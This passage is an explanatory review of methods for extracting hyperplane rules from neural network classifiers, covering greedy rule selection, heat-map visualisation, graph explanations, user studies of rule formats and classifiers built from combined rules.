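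The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. If each hyperplane cuts off exactly one positive, and no two cut off the same one, then losing as few positives as possible means using the fewest hyperplanes that together keep out all the negatives. This is the set cover problem, a known NP-hard problem that asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. Any instance of set cover can arise here, because samples can produce any pattern of zeros and ones in a space with at least as many dimensions as hyperplanes. With 50 candidates, an exhaustive search would check about 1.1 quadrillion combinations.

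Lam and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the ICCV paper by proving that the task is a "submodular cost submodular cover" problem. A count is submodular if additions bring diminishing returns, as they do for both counts here. A hyperplane added to a polytope removes at least as many samples as it would from a smaller polytope inside it, because any sample the hyperplane removes from the smaller polytope is also removed from the larger one.

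Both versions therefore use a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never goes back. The patent version starts with an empty set S and keeps adding the hyperplane t with the lowest value of

(G_A(S ∪ {t}) + e₁) / (G_B(S ∪ {t}) + e₂)

where S ∪ {t} is S with t added. The tiny constants e₁ and e₂ prevent zeros above and below the line. The one above also breaks ties between hyperplanes that cost nothing, in favour of the one that keeps out more negatives. The algorithm stops when it has kept out every negative it can, or when the rule reaches a maximum size that the user has set.

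### A worked example

Suppose there are six positives, p0 to p5, with p0 as the seed, and four negatives, n1 to n4. Four searches have produced the hyperplanes h1 to h4. This table combines A and B:

| Sample | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 (seed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
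| n2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| n4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The column for h1, for instance, shows that it cuts off p5 and keeps out n1 and n2. Leaving out the tiny constants, the greedy algorithm compares these ratios of positives lost to negatives kept out:

| Step | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0/1 | 2/3 | 1/1 | h2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | | 2/4 | 1/2 | h1 |
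| 3 | | | 2/4 | 2/4 | h3 |

The algorithm takes h2 first because h2 removes no positives. After h1, only n4 is still inside, and h3 and h4 can each remove it while also removing one more positive. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie by taking the first in the list, h3. The rule then excludes all the negatives and covers p0, p1, p2 and p3, four of the six positives.

By now h1 is unnecessary. The negatives it keeps out, n1 and n2, are also on the far side of h3, and so is p5. Pruning removes it, which leaves a rule with two conditions:

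if an input is on the seed's side of h2 and on the seed's side of h3, then it has the seed's class.

If the tie had gone to h4, the rule would still have covered four positives, but with p4 instead of p3. It would also have needed all three of its hyperplanes, because each would exclude a negative that the other two let in. An arbitrary choice can change both which inputs a rule covers and how many conditions a person has to read. The random choice of contrasting samples has a similar effect, so two runs with the same seed input may give different rules.

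No other combination does better in this example, but the greedy algorithm can miss the best rule in other cases. Suppose one hyperplane excludes one positive and two of three negatives, a ratio of 1/2, while a second excludes two different positives and all three negatives, a ratio of 2/3. The algorithm takes the first hyperplane and then still needs the second to exclude the last negative. It loses three positives, while the second hyperplane alone would have lost only two. Lam and colleagues call their algorithm a heuristic and give no limit on how far its result can be from the best one.

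The conference version computes the ratio from what each hyperplane would change instead of from the running totals. In step 2 it would compare 1/2 for h1 with 2/3 for h3 and 1/1 for h4, so it makes the same choices here. Its numerator actually counts removed reference images of every class, which adds 1 to each ratio but doesn't change their order.

The difference matters when candidates are duplicates, which is likely whenever two searches end on the same stretch of boundary. Suppose a fifth hyperplane, h5, is identical to h1. After the patent version has chosen h2 and h1, adding h5 would change nothing, so h5's ratio is still 1/3. The ratios of h3 and h4 are 1/2, so the algorithm adds the useless h5 next. If the user has set a limit of three hyperplanes, it stops there with n4 still inside. The conference version's ratio is better because under it h5, which would remove no further negatives,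 would not be worth considering.

### Tightening and pruning

Lam and colleagues suggest an optional step after the algorithm finishes. If the rule will be used to classify new inputs, they recommend tightening it with more hyperplanes from the pool, which shrinks the polytope and makes it less likely to contain unseen inputs of other classes. If people will inspect the rule, they recommend pruning hyperplanes so that there is less to inspect.

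The two steps have opposite effects. Pruning removes h1 from the example because h1 makes no difference to the samples, and tightening would add it back for the same reason. h1 could still affect whether the rule covers an unseen input, which could lie on the seed's side of h2 and h3 but beyond h1.

As written, the tightening step mistakenly adds every hyperplane that does not decrease G_A or G_B. Adding a hyperplane can never decrease the number of samples outside, so this would add the whole pool, including h4, which cuts off p3. The intended rule must be to add only hyperplanes that do not increase G_A, meaning those that cut off no additional positives.

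Pruning has to remove hyperplanes one at a time, because two identical hyperplanes each look unnecessary while the other is there, and removing both could let negatives in. As described, it removes only hyperplanes that affect neither count, so it would not repair the greedy mistake above, where the first hyperplane no longer keeps out any negative by itself but still cuts off a positive. Dropping every hyperplane that isn't needed to keep out negatives would shorten that rule and recover the positive.

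### Negatives that no candidate can keep out

In principle, a rule with no errors always exists for a ReLU network. The network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces, and the hyperplanes containing those pieces cut the space into cells. The boundary never passes through the inside of a cell, so all the inputs in a cell get the same class. Lam and colleagues therefore begin the ICCV paper with an ideal version of the problem, which is to find the polytope that covers the most reference images without covering any of another class.

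A large network has too many such hyperplanes to list, so both versions work with a sample of them. The sample leaves out parts of the boundary, so a cell can contain more than one class. Suppose the worked example had a fifth negative, n5, on the seed's side of all four hyperplanes. No choice of hyperplanes would exclude it, and a method that required zero errors would find no rule.

The conference version therefore tolerates up to δ wrongly covered images. It sets δ to τ, the number of reference images of other classes that are on the seed's side of every candidate. This is the lowest value for which a solution exists. With n5 included, δ would be 1.

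The patent version does the same with the condition G_B(R) = G_B(H), which only requires the rule to exclude what the whole pool can exclude. The two problems are identical when they use the same candidates and samples. In the conference version, the number of wrongly covered images can't be below τ and isn't allowed to be above it, so it always equals τ. Maximizing the number of images covered therefore also maximizes the number of positives covered.

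A higher tolerance might sometimes give a better rule. In the original example, with four negatives, allowing one error would make h2 and h1 sufficient. The rule would cover five positives instead of four, but it would also cover the negative n4, so its fidelity on the samples it covers would fall from 100 to 83 percent. The patent version would produce the same rule if the user allowed only two hyperplanes. With thousands of samples, one extra error would hardly affect fidelity and could let the rule cover many more positives.

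Setting δ to the minimum can also make a larger pool produce a worse rule. Suppose a new candidate, h6, keeps out n5 but cuts off p1, p2 and p3. The condition then requires the rule to keep out n5, which only h6 can do. The best possible rule now covers two positives, p0 and p4, down from four.

Using more candidate hyperplanes seems to help, up to a point. Lam and colleagues tried pools of 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 70. Very small pools gave rules with low fidelity because they contained too few boundaries to approximate the network's behaviour. Fidelity rose with pool size and then levelled off. The researchers used 50 hyperplanes in their other experiments.

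### Between the samples

Both versions check a rule only against the samples, so they can miss errors elsewhere. In the single-number network, suppose the reference images are at −1, 0.5 and 0.8, where the output is A, and at 2.5 and 4, where it is B. The gradients at 0.5 and 0.8 give the hyperplane t = 2, and those at 2.5 and 4 give the true boundary, t = 1.5. Both hyperplanes separate the five images correctly, so their columns in the tables are identical and the algorithm has no basis for choosing the better one. If it picks t = 2, the rule "if t is below 2, then A" is correct for every reference image but wrong for every input between 1.5 and 2. In this case, tightening would fix the rule by adding the other hyperplane.

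The search would have avoided this error, but it cannot rule out others. In a space with 100,000 dimensions, a polytope can contain a pocket of another class where no sample lies. If no search crosses its border, the tables don't show that the pocket exists.

The patent application describes inputs inside the polytope as "likely to be classified in a first category" and those outside as likely to be in the other category. The second claim is weaker, because a single convex polytope rarely contains a whole class. In the worked example, two of the six samples outside the rule are positives. A rule built around one seed is best read as covering part of a class, with other rules needed for the rest.

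New inputs give a fairer estimate of a rule's fidelity than the samples used to build it. In one of the ICCV experiments, Lam and colleagues extracted 20 rules from a network that distinguished photographs of food from other photographs. The rules matched the network on 99.84 percent of the reference images they covered and on 98.54 percent of the unseen images they covered. Fidelity was still high on the unseen images, but the rules disagreed with the network about nine times as often.

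Testing on more new inputs reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. If a rule agrees with the network on all 1,000 randomly chosen new inputs, one can be 95 percent confident that it disagrees on less than about 0.3 percent of inputs from the same source. That figure does not apply to photographs from a different camera or to inputs altered to mislead the network. The test also does not show that the rule is true in Wurm's strict sense, which allows no exceptions.

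## How an extracted boundary is shown to people

Lam and colleagues draw heat maps to show which parts of a photograph help keep it on its side of the boundary. A person would learn little from reading the weights themselves, since a hyperplane in VGG-19 has 100,352 of them.

### From weights to a heat map

VGG-19's feature map for a photograph is a stack of 512 grids, called channels, with 14 by 14 cells each. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and a high value in a cell means the pattern is present in that part of the photograph. Let Wₖ(i, j) be the hyperplane's weight for row i and column j of channel k, and let ψₖ(x) be channel k for the image x. Computing the heat map takes four steps.

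1. If W·ψ(x) + b is negative, reverse the signs of W and b, so that a positive result always means the image's own side.
2. Average the weights in each channel over its Z cells (here 196): αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ Wₖ(i, j).
3. Multiply each channel by its average weight, add up the channels cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero: heat = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ ψₖ(x)).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and convert the values to colours.

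On a 224-by-224 photograph, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map cannot mark anything finer.

Step 2 turns 100,352 weights into 512 and ignores where in the picture a pattern matters. Suppose a feature map has two channels with two cells each, one for the left side of the picture and one for the right:

| Channel | Values (left, right) | Weights (left, right) | Average weight | Contribution to W·ψ(x) |
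|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 2 | 0 | 6 |

The heat map is 1 × (4, 0) + 0 × (0, 3) = (4, 0), so it colours only the left side, but the right side contributes 6 of the 10 units that keep the image on its side of the boundary. Multiplying each value by its own weight would give the correct map, (4, 6). Averaging introduces little error when a channel's weights are similar everywhere, but the tail of the network can give the same pattern different weights in different places.

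Lam and colleagues adapted the formula from Grad-CAM, which explains one image at a time and averages the gradient of one class's logit at that image. In their version, W is the gradient of the gap between the two highest logits, so a pattern that raises both equally, such as fur when the classes are dogs and cats, cancels out. The channel weights also come from the boundary, so every image the rule covers gets the same weights.

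### A grid of images and boundaries

In the patent application, Lam and colleagues arrange the heat maps in a grid with a row for each image and a column for each boundary. Their example has four photographs of dogs and three boundaries, with the most relevant regions in red and less relevant ones in orange and yellow. Each row shows how one photograph meets each condition of the rule, and each column shows which regions of the different photographs are relevant to one condition. All the photographs must lie inside the same polytope.

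The application describes several additions, including a box around the pixels whose heat exceeds a threshold, which may suit a doctor looking for a damaged spot on a retina. A program can also label each map with the class on the other side of the boundary. In a network that distinguishes healthy retinas from three diseases, the doctor could use the label to see which disease a region of the image counts against. With only two classes, every label would be the same.

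A report can accompany the grid, listing the order in which the greedy algorithm chose the boundaries, how many samples each one separates, and how many boundaries face each of the other classes. For example, if five of a rule's seven boundaries faced the same disease, that disease would probably be the hardest to distinguish from the rule's class.

The order can mislead, however. In the previous section's worked example, the algorithm chose h2 before h3, but h2 keeps out only one of the four negatives and h3 keeps out the other three. Lam and colleagues suggest that a program could summarise a rule by showing only the heat map of the boundary chosen first, which here would be the less important one. The conference version instead averages the maps of all the boundaries.

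The rows of the grid need an order too, so both versions rank images by their similarity to the seed. The conference version measures the distance between the seed x and another image x′ as

Dist(x, x′) = Σₕ |Wₕ·ψ(x) − Wₕ·ψ(x′)|

where the sum runs over the rule's boundaries. Two images are close if they are at similar depths behind every boundary, even if they differ in ways that do not affect the rule. The formula in the patent application leaves out the absolute values, which looks like a mistake. If an image differs from the seed by 5 on one boundary and by −5 on another, the differences cancel and the image counts as identical to the seed.

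Lam and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a network that classifies faces as male or female. For a photograph of a woman, the four most similar images were all of adult women, and the heat maps marked the eyes and eyebrows in each. When images were ranked by ordinary distance between feature maps, one of the top four was of a baby. In a second example, the network had classified a photograph of people outdoors as "non-food". The rule's nearest images all contained people, while the nearest by ordinary distance showed natural scenery. Grad-CAM and two related methods marked people in the original photograph but scenery in the images nearest by ordinary distance. This inconsistency may be partly due to the choice of images, which differed from those used with the rule.

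### Tests on photographs

For the ICCV paper, Lam and colleagues trained a VGG-19 network on each of four collections: cats and dogs, male and female faces, retinal scans (healthy or with one of three diseases), and food and other objects. They used 2,500 reference images per class, or all 3,000 training images for the food task, and sampled 50 boundaries for each rule. They built 40 rules for the retinal network and 20 for each of the others.

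To test the heat maps, they took 1,000 unseen images from each collection, kept the 20 percent of pixels with the most heat and blacked out the rest. They then ran the masked image through the network. If Y is the original score for the predicted class and Y′ the score after masking, the drop is

max(0, Y − Y′) / Y

The first measure is the average percentage drop in an image's score, where a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25 percent and a rise counts as no drop. The second is the share of images whose score rises. A good map should produce a small average drop and many rises, because it keeps the pixels that support the class and removes distracting ones.

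The comparison included Grad-CAM, its refinement Grad-CAM++, and Score-CAM, which aims to keep the masked image's score as high as possible. It also included ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar ones into concepts. The table gives the average drop first and the share of rises second, in percent:

| Images | Lam and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
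| Cats and dogs | 2.0 / 30.7 | 2.3 / 32.9 | 3.1 / 29.1 | 3.7 / 28.1 | 36.3 / 1.4 |
| Male and female faces | 12.7 / 6.1 | 23.0 / 4.4 | 29.5 / 3.5 | 23.9 / 3.3 | 46.4 / 2.3 |
| Retinas | 12.6 / 27.5 | 35.3 / 22.0 | 21.0 / 23.2 | 14.1 / 25.6 | 65.4 / 4.4 |
| Food and other objects | 8.1 / 26.7 | 9.2 / 23.3 | 9.0 / 22.1 | 10.4 / 19.6 | 39.9 / 24.8 |

The boundary maps had the smallest average drop on all four collections. They also had the most rises on every collection except cats and dogs, where Grad-CAM had more. Their average drop was much smaller than the best competitor's on faces, but at most 1.6 points smaller on the other collections.

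The test also favours the boundary maps, because it measures how well an explanation of one image carries over to others. Grad-CAM normally computes new channel weights for each image, but here it reused the weights from the nearest of 20 or 40 example images. When Lam and colleagues tested each method on the image it had explained, Score-CAM had a slightly smaller drop than the boundary maps on three of the four collections. The results therefore support the claim that boundary maps are reusable, but they don't show that someone who wants to understand a single photograph should prefer them.

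The pixel test also doesn't measure the fidelity of the rules, which Lam and colleagues checked separately. The heat map depends on b, which fixes the position of the hyperplane, only through the choice of sign in step 1. In the single-number network of the previous section, the true boundary at t = 1.5 and the false one at t = 2 would produce the same kind of map. A rule can also have perfect fidelity and a misleading map, for example when averaging hides half of the picture. The experiment averaged the maps of all the boundaries in a rule, so it can't show whether each boundary captures a separate factor, which was one of the main arguments for using several.

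Blacking out 80 percent of a photograph also creates an image unlike any natural one, which is Lam and colleagues' own objection to LIME.

The researchers also tested the explanations on 20 people with no knowledge of eye disease. After reading a ten-minute tutorial, each person judged whether 50 retinal scans were healthy or showed diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina. A definite answer scored 2 points if correct and −2 if wrong, a "maybe" scored 1 or −1, and "not sure" scored 0. Everyone saw the network's answers. The network was 97 percent accurate, but they told participants it was 80 percent accurate, to imitate users who distrust a model. The same people then judged the same scans again in a new order, this time able to view heat maps and similar images if they chose.

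People who used the explanations more often also improved more between the two rounds, and Lam and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped. But everyone did the round with explanations second, and no control group repeated the task without them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Conscientious people may also both use the explanations more and learn more. Participants could also have improved just by trusting the network more. Because the network was 97 percent accurate, someone who always gave its answer as "definite" would expect to score 94 out of 100 without looking at the scans.

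### Finding the edges that change an answer

The pixel test checks that the class survives when only the highlighted part remains. A stricter test also removes the highlighted part and checks that the class changes. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) trained an explainer called RCExplainer to meet both requirements. It works on graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The explanation is a small set of edges.

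RCExplainer first finds polytopes much as the conference version does, using the numbers that the network computes for a whole graph after its last convolutional layer. It then trains a small second network that gives each edge a value M between 0 and 1 for how likely the edge is to belong in the explanation. During training, one copy of the graph, G₁, weights each edge by M to approximate the explanation, and another, G₂, weights each edge by 1 − M to approximate what remains without it.

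Let Bᵢ(G) be the value of wᵢ·v + bᵢ for boundary i, where v is the list of numbers for graph G. Its sign shows which side of the boundary the graph is on. For each graph, training minimises

λ·L_same + (1 − λ)·L_opp + β·R_sparse + μ·R_discrete

L_same = average over i of σ(−Bᵢ(G)·Bᵢ(G₁))

L_opp = minimum over i of σ(Bᵢ(G)·Bᵢ(G₂))

where σ is the sigmoid function. R_sparse is the sum of the M values, which keeps the explanation small. R_discrete is the average of −M·log M − (1 − M)·log(1 − M), which pushes each M towards 0 or 1. After training, the explanation consists of the edges with M above 0.5.

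L_same uses an average because the explanation should be on the same side of every boundary as the original graph. L_opp uses a minimum because crossing one boundary is enough to leave the polytope. Suppose there are two boundaries and the original graph has B = 1 for both. If the explanation has values of 3 and 2, L_same is the average of σ(−3) and σ(−2), or about 0.08. If the remainder has values of 2 and −3, it has crossed the second boundary, and L_opp is σ(−3), or about 0.05. If it had stayed inside with values of 2 and 1, L_opp would be σ(1), or about 0.73.

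A polytope usually covers only part of a class, so a graph can leave the polytope and stay in the same class. The loss therefore rewards removals that are likely to change the predicted class, but a user has to run the network on the remaining graph to check whether it changed.

Bajaj and colleagues measured how much the network's confidence fell when they removed the explanation. They call this "fidelity", though it doesn't measure agreement between rules and a network. On two collections of about 4,000 molecules each and one of artificial graphs, RCExplainer caused the largest fall at every explanation size they compared. A version trained to use the network's confidence directly, instead of the boundaries, did significantly worse, which is good evidence that the boundaries help.

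RCExplainer's explanations were also stable. Bajaj and colleagues randomly altered some nodes and edges without changing the predicted class, then checked whether the eight most important edges stayed the same. RCExplainer did best on all three datasets, although PGExplainer, an earlier method that also trains a network to pick edges, came close on one set of molecules. Both took about 0.01 seconds per graph, compared with 1.2 to 78 seconds for methods that start from scratch on each graph.

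On four artificial tasks, the class of a node depended on a planted pattern, such as five nodes joined in the shape of a house. RCExplainer scored from 0.993 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect, for ranking the pattern's edges above the others. On a second measure, accuracy, it came first on three tasks and scored slightly below PGM-Explainer on the fourth, with 0.916 against 0.926. These scores are valid only if the network relies on the planted pattern, which is plausible because the networks were at least 95 percent accurate.

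The ICCV experiments left open whether separate boundaries reveal separate reasons. An example from Bajaj and colleagues tests this with graphs from three classes. Each class had two patterns and shared one with each of the other classes. For a graph of class 1, the boundary with class 2 highlighted the pattern that class 2 lacks, and the boundary with class 3 highlighted the other. Averaging over both boundaries would have mixed the two patterns. Although artificial, the example makes a good case for showing boundaries one at a time and labelling them.

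### Text, scorecards, trees and drawings

Heat maps are necessary because feature-map values have no names. When the features are entries in a table, a program can print the rule as text. The REMIX software from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also includes an interface for viewing and interacting with a rule set. Printed text is less helpful when an oblique condition has many terms, and most people would want something simpler.

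Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured what simplification costs. They started from a readable classifier instead of a neural network. It multiplies the features together, each raised to a learned power. Their example of a credit risk score is

z = c · utilization^1.4 · months_employed^−0.9 · age^−0.4

with c positive. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so a threshold on z is an oblique condition on the logarithms of the features. The same condition can take several forms:

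| Form | What the reader sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | the formula above and a threshold | nothing |
| Directional rule | risk is high when utilization is high and employment and age are low | how much each feature matters |
| Scorecard | high utilization 5 points, short employment 3, low age 1; flag at 6 points | exact values of features; effects are rounded |
| Tally | one point for each of the three; flag at 2 points | exact values, and how much each feature matters |

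"High" and "low" here mean above and below the median in the training data. The scorecard and the tally disagree on one of the eight combinations. A young applicant with short employment but low utilization gets 4 points on the scorecard, which is too few for a flag, but 2 in the tally, which is enough for one.

For the directional rule, Lumadjeng and colleagues derived a formula that predicts how well it preserves the ranking of applicants. Let β be the list of powers, d the list of their signs and Σ the covariance matrix of the features' logarithms. Then

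ρ = βᵀΣd / √(βᵀΣβ · dᵀΣd) and τ = (2/π)·arcsin(ρ)

where τ is the share of pairs of applicants that both versions rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The second equation holds for normal distributions and others with a similar shape. If the logarithms are uncorrelated and vary equally, the powers in the example give ρ = 0.91 and τ = 0.73, so the two versions agree on about 86 percent of pairs. With powers of 5, −0.1 and −0.1, they would agree on only about 70 percent. A list of directions is therefore a poor summary when one feature dominates.

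Across four financial datasets, dropping weak features barely reduced fidelity or accuracy, while other simplifications could reduce fidelity faster than accuracy. Finance professionals and AI researchers judged the simplified forms easier to read, but the two groups preferred different ones.

A drawing of a decision tree also lets readers see what happens when a condition fails. A two-dimensional plot shows everything at once, but it is exact only when there are two features. Both versions of Lam and colleagues' method are illustrated with drawings in which three lines enclose a group of dogs in a triangle. They point out that the real space has many more dimensions, but the drawings also wrongly suggest that the rules enclose a bounded region. That would take at least one more hyperplane than there are dimensions, or 100,353 for VGG-19's feature maps. A rule with 50 hyperplanes or fewer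 therefore never closes off a region by itself and can cover inputs very far from any of the samples.

### What people can do with a rule

Whether people can use a rule is a better test of its readability than its size. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested this in a controlled study with 340 people recruited online. The study used small neural networks trained to judge the quality of wines and whether mushrooms were edible, with six features for each task. Participants saw a network simplified into a decision tree two or three levels deep, a list of three or six nonzero weights to multiply by the features and add up, or a mixture of both. The trees and the weights each matched the network on 90 percent of the examples shown.

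In the first task, participants predicted the network's answer, sometimes with the description in view and sometimes from memory. Guessing would have been right half of the time. With the tree in view, they were right 78.7 percent of the time on mushrooms and 74.8 percent on wine, but from memory they were right only 63.9 percent of the time on each. People who had studied weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them. On mushrooms, the tree was clearly better than the weights when participants could look at the description, since those using the weights were right only 65.6 percent of the time. On wine, the weights were better from memory, at 72.3 percent.

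Interviews with 24 students suggest why. To use a tree from memory, they had to recall each feature, its threshold and which feature came next, and one mistake could make the answer wrong. With weights, many ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which answer each feature made more likely.

The second task was to change one feature so that the network's answer changed. This is close to asking where the boundary is, and people were bad at it. On wine, they succeeded 26.8 percent of the time with trees and 43.6 percent with weights, while on mushrooms the difference was not significant. Participants with trees tended to make small changes, probably because they moved a feature just past a threshold in the tree. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' simulations, simulated participants succeeded more often when they made larger changes. This suggests that the trees' thresholds were some distance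 from the network's boundaries, even though the trees matched the network on 90 percent of examples.

The size of the descriptions had no significant effect, but the study compared only small ones. A tree with three levels has at most eight paths, far fewer than the rules in many extracted sets. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also excluded 300 other people who failed a simple comprehension check, so the results describe people who already understood the format.

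Other studies show that the format people like best is not always the one that helps them most. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three formats for explaining predictions about business processes. Participants found rules the most satisfying and easiest to understand, but none of the formats significantly changed their confidence in their decisions. Explanations of what would have to change for a different outcome improved performance, but participants liked them less.

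In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), the 30 participants preferred explanations in ordinary language and maps of important features, and were quicker with both. However, they made fewer mistakes in a row with decision trees, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see why the last decision had been wrong. Opinions of rule-based explanations were divided in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), where people assessed loan applications. Twelve participants called the explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 comments were complaints that they were hard to understand or gave no reasons for the rules.

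No format seems best for every purpose. If people can keep the description in front of them, a small tree is a reasonable choice, especially when features interact. Weights are easier to remember and may help more in working out what to change.

### Where, but not what

The main objection to heat maps is that they show where a network finds its evidence, but not what the evidence is. In the patent application, Lam and colleagues say that a developer needs to know whether a self-driving car recognises a stop sign by its letters or by less reliable features such as its colour and shape. These features are all in the same place, so a heat map covering the sign would look much the same in each case, particularly when each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Similarly, the face network's maps mark eyes and eyebrows, but the network could be responding to their shape, to make-up or to contrast with the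 skin.

Lam and colleagues show several images with the same rule. If the marked regions have only one thing in common, a viewer can guess what the network responds to, and a label for the class on the other side of the boundary narrows it down further. This works less well when features always occur together. Nearly all stop signs are red and have the same letters, so more photographs of them would not show whether the network responds to the colour or the letters. The developer would have to change the letters, keep the colour and run the network again. Another approach is to write rules using visual features that already have names, such as "red" or "striped".

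A second objection is that heat maps are unreliable. Bajaj and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who found that tiny changes to an image can greatly change the explanation, even though the image looks the same and the network gives it the same class. Bajaj and colleagues also warn that explanations based on noisy gradients can mislead.

Boundary maps avoid part of this problem. The channel weights come from a boundary shared by many images, so changing one image doesn't affect them. But the map also depends on that image's own feature map, which a small change can alter, and an image altered enough may fall outside the rule. The noise experiments with RCExplainer suggest that shared boundaries make explanations more stable, but those experiments tested only random changes to graphs. Changes designed to fool the explanation would be a harder test.

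Explanations need to be reliable because people may not notice when one is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of text and visual explanations for clinical decisions, found that participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both text and visual explanations. They spent no more time on a case when the explanation was incorrect than when it was correct.

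## Classifiers built from extracted rules

A rule built around one seed usually covers only part of a class. To describe more of a network's behaviour, Lam and colleagues build rules around many seeds and combine them into a classifier.

### Repeating the extraction from new seeds

The procedure in the patent application takes a list of n samples, a target share p of samples to cover, and a maximum number of rules T.

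1. It starts with an empty set of rules and takes the first sample as the seed.
2. It builds a rule around the seed, gives the rule the class that the network gives the seed, and adds it to the set.
3. It counts the samples that lie inside at least one rule. If the count exceeds p·n, or if the set contains T rules, it stops. Otherwise it takes the next sample as the seed and returns to step 2.

With 5,000 samples and a target of 95 percent, the procedure stops once the rules cover more than 4,750 samples, unless it reaches T rules first.

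As written, the procedure does not skip samples that an earlier rule already covers. The second seed may lie well inside the first rule, and the rule built around it may add almost no coverage. The conference version spreads its seeds out by clustering the feature maps of the reference images and using the image nearest the centre of each cluster as a seed.

To classify a new input, a program finds the rules that cover it and combines their votes. The rules apply to feature maps, so every input must still pass through the front part of the network, and the classifier replaces only the tail. In VGG-19, the tail contains about 120 million of the network's 140 million weights, while a shared pool of 50 hyperplanes has about 5 million, so the classifier is much smaller than the network. It is hardly any faster, though, because the front part does more than 99 percent of the arithmetic. The rules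 also don't explain how the front part turns pixels into feature maps. Only rules built on raw inputs, which the application also allows, could replace the whole network.

### How closely the combined rules match the network

The application mentions experiments that suggest "faithfulness", but its description gives no fidelity figure for this classifier. The ICCV paper does give figures for a similar one, with 20 or 40 rules per network as in the heat-map test. There, Lam and colleagues did not use a vote. When several rules covered an image, the rule that covered the most reference images decided. These are averages over five runs, on 1,000 unseen images from each collection:

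| Images | Coverage | Fidelity on covered images | Fidelity if uncovered images count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Male and female faces | 98.2% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Retinas | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Food and other objects | 99.7% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

The last column is the product of the other two, computed before rounding.

These are very good results for so few rules, but much of the performance probably comes from the front part. Training shapes the feature maps so that the tail can separate the classes, which makes the classes easier for any classifier to separate. Lam and colleagues did not test a simpler classifier on the same feature maps, such as one that gives each image the class of the nearest seed, so it is unclear how much the hyperplanes contribute.

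Coverage was so high in these tests that the treatment of uncovered images hardly mattered. It matters more in a small example with ten inputs. The rules cover eight of them and give seven of those eight the same class as the network. The other two get a default class, which matches the network on one. Fidelity is 7/8 = 0.875 on the covered inputs and 8/10 = 0.80 overall. In general,

overall fidelity = c·f + (1 − c)·d

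where c is the coverage, f is the fidelity on covered inputs and d is the share of uncovered inputs on which the default matches the network. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80. Without a default, the classifier would match the network on only 70 percent of all inputs, because it would have no answer for two of them.

### Overlaps and gaps

Unordered rules can conflict where they overlap and leave gaps where none applies, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, compare ways to handle overlaps, using an example about flight delays:

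- if it is winter and snowing, the chance of a delay is 72 percent;
- if the flight leaves a large hub between 17:00 and 21:00, the chance is 35 percent;
- if the aircraft's previous flight was late and it has less than 40 minutes on the ground, the chance is 68 percent;
- otherwise, the chance is 15 percent.

A flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 in December snow meets the first two rules. To compare the methods, suppose 300 past flights met the snow rule, 900 met the evening rule, and 60 met both, and that 48 of those 60 were late.

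| Method | Chance of a delay |
|---|---|
| Ordered list with the snow rule first | 72% |
| Ordered list with the evening rule first | 35% |
| The rule with the better score, such as accuracy | 72% or 35% |
| Average of the two rules, weighted by number of flights | 44% |
| Share of late flights among those that met either rule | 42% |

A simple vote would end in a tie, since one rule predicts a delay and the other does not.

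In an ordered list, the evening rule applies only when the snow rule does not, but the evening rule doesn't state this condition. Yang and van Leeuwen argue that ranking rules by a score is even harder to follow, because the condition is still there but the reader can't see the ranking. Lam and colleagues' method has this drawback because it chooses the rule with the most reference images. With a weighted average, no single rule explains the answer.

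The last row is Yang and van Leeuwen's own method, TURS. It treats the flight as one that met the snow rule or the evening rule, so both rules can be read exactly as printed. But 42 percent is a poor estimate here, because 80 percent of the flights that met both rules were late. TURS tries to avoid such cases during learning. Yang and van Leeuwen prove that overlaps between rules with different probabilities make the predictions worse on average, so a search for good predictions favours rules that have similar probabilities if they overlap.

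A network gives each input one class, so if an extracted "dog" rule and an extracted "cat" rule both cover an image, at least one of them is wrong about how the network classifies it. Voting among the rules may pick the wrong one. It may also count the same evidence several times, because the patent's procedure can build nearly identical rules around similar seeds. Three such "dog" rules would outvote one "cat" rule, although together they are hardly more reliable than a single "dog" rule. Weighting rules by fidelity would reduce the influence of bad rules, but not of duplicates.

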